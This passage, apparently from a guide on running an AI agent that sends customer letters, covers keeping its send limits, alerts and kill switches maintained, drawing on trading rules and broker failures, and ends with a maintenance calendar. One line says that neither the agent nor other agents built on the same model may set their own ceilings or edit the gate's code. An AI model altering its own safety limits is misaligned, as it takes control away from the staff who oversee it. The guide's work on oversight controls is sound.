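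A ceiling can become too loose without anyone changing it. Suppose an agent sends 600 letters a day under a daily limit of 900. If half the customers switch to the telephone, it sends only 300, and the limit is now three times normal traffic instead of one and a half times. Staff should compare each limit with current traffic, even when the settings file is unchanged.

Muted alerts are hard to notice because a healthy system sends no alerts either. An employee might mute bounce alerts for a weekend while a large customer moves its mail server, then forget to restore them. A mute should expire like any other override. The company can also send a weekly test alert that the person on duty must answer, which would reveal a mute, a changed telephone number or an alert that goes to a former employee. The test should require an answer because staff can ignore an alert that was delivered, as Knight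 Capital's staff generally did with the warning e-mails.

New tools and teams may never get limits. The SEC found this in a part of the Goldman case unrelated to the $1 orders. For several months the bank left some business units out of its calculation of how much capital it was using, so it underestimated its risk. It also updated the calculation only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to shut off orders when the total passed the limit.

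The mail agent would have the same problem if a developer gave it a tool for sending text messages and nobody added those messages to the count. The gate should treat a missing limit as zero, so that a new tool doesn't work until someone sets a limit for it. That inconvenience gives people a reason to set one.

### What trading rules require

Financial regulators require firms to keep maintaining their controls. Since July 2011, brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange have had to comply with the American Market Access Rule. Some had previously let customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program can place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million at 300 shares each and $20 a share. Those 120,000 orders correspond to the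 r × T term in the formula for unwanted letters.

The rule requires checks before an order reaches the market, including limits on credit or capital and a block on orders that appear to be mistakes. Only authorised people and accounts may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy them from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customers whose orders the controls check, and only the broker may decide to adjust the controls. The SEC refused to let brokers rely on technology developed by customers, even though it accepted that such technology might be effective, because customers would in effect be policing themselves. Customers may add stricter limits of their own. The broker must also examine the technology rather than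 rely on a supplier's assurance, even if the supplier is an exchange.

The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls are effective and document the result. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

In the European Union, a regulation known as RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also assess their own systems and controls every year and produce a validation report.

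Some of these duties suit AI agents well, while others depend on features of markets:

| Duty | Does it carry over to an agent that sends and posts? |
|---|---|
| Check each action before it takes effect | Yes, at a gate before the commit point |
| Keep the controls in the firm's own hands | Yes, with the agent in the customer's place |
| Limit access to authorised people and accounts | Yes |
| Report completed actions to staff at once | Yes, from the sending service's log |
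| Review the controls every year and have a senior person sign | Yes, as a minimum |
| Cap the use of credit or capital | Only for payments, because letters have no common unit of value |
| Reject orders far from the market price | No, because no market sets a normal value for a letter |
| Cancel unexecuted orders | Only for letters still in the company's own queue |

Exclusive control is the most useful of these duties. The agent shouldn't set its own ceilings or edit the gate's code, and neither should other agents built on the same model. If the company buys the agent and its limits from one supplier, it should be able to adjust and test the limits without the supplier's help.

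The options exchanges later cancelled many of Goldman's trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on obvious errors. No one can withdraw a letter that a customer has read, so an agent's controls have to stop more errors before the commit point than a broker's do.

A manager's signature on an internal form also means less than a chief executive's certification to a regulator. The chief executive risks a penalty if the information is false, but the manager may risk nothing. A company can make the signature matter more by sending the form to its board with the year's overrides and failed tests.

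An annual review can confirm that a company has done its regular checks, but it can't replace them. If a hidden fault arises once every two years and only a yearly test finds it, the control is broken about a quarter of the time. The failures at Knight and Goldman both happened after brokers had to comply with the Market Access Rule, and Merrill Lynch had reviewed its controls without asking whether the limits were low enough.

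### A maintenance calendar

The mail company could follow this calendar alongside its drills:

| When | Task | Who does it | What counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Read the log of overrides and mutes, and confirm that expired ones have ended | Person on duty | The gate's current limits match the approved list |
| Every week | Send a test alert | Person on duty | Someone answers within five minutes |
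| Every month | Compare the agent's tools and keys with the list of ceilings | Developer who didn't add the tools | Every tool has a ceiling, and every unused key is cancelled |
| Every month | Compare the gate's count of letters with the mail provider's | Operations staff | Staff can explain every difference |
| Every quarter | Compare each limit with recent traffic, and lower any that has become too loose | Owner of the agent | Each limit has a written reason and a new review date |
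| Every quarter | Check who can stop, restart and override, and remove people who have left | Owner of the agent | Everyone on the list has logged in and used a test switch |
| Every six months | Turn off each shared service in a test copy | Operations staff | At least one control still stops letters in every case |
| Every year | Review all the controls, overrides and failed tests | Someone outside the team that runs the agent | A director signs the report, with a deadline for each repair |

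Some checks should happen before the next scheduled date. A new model, tool or mail provider, or a change to the gate, can invalidate earlier tests, so staff should repeat the affected launch tests before the agent sends real mail again. If people request the same override three times in a quarter, staff should promptly find out why. Either the limit no longer fits the work, in which case the company should recalculate it and change it openly, or the limit is right and something keeps pushing the agent over it.
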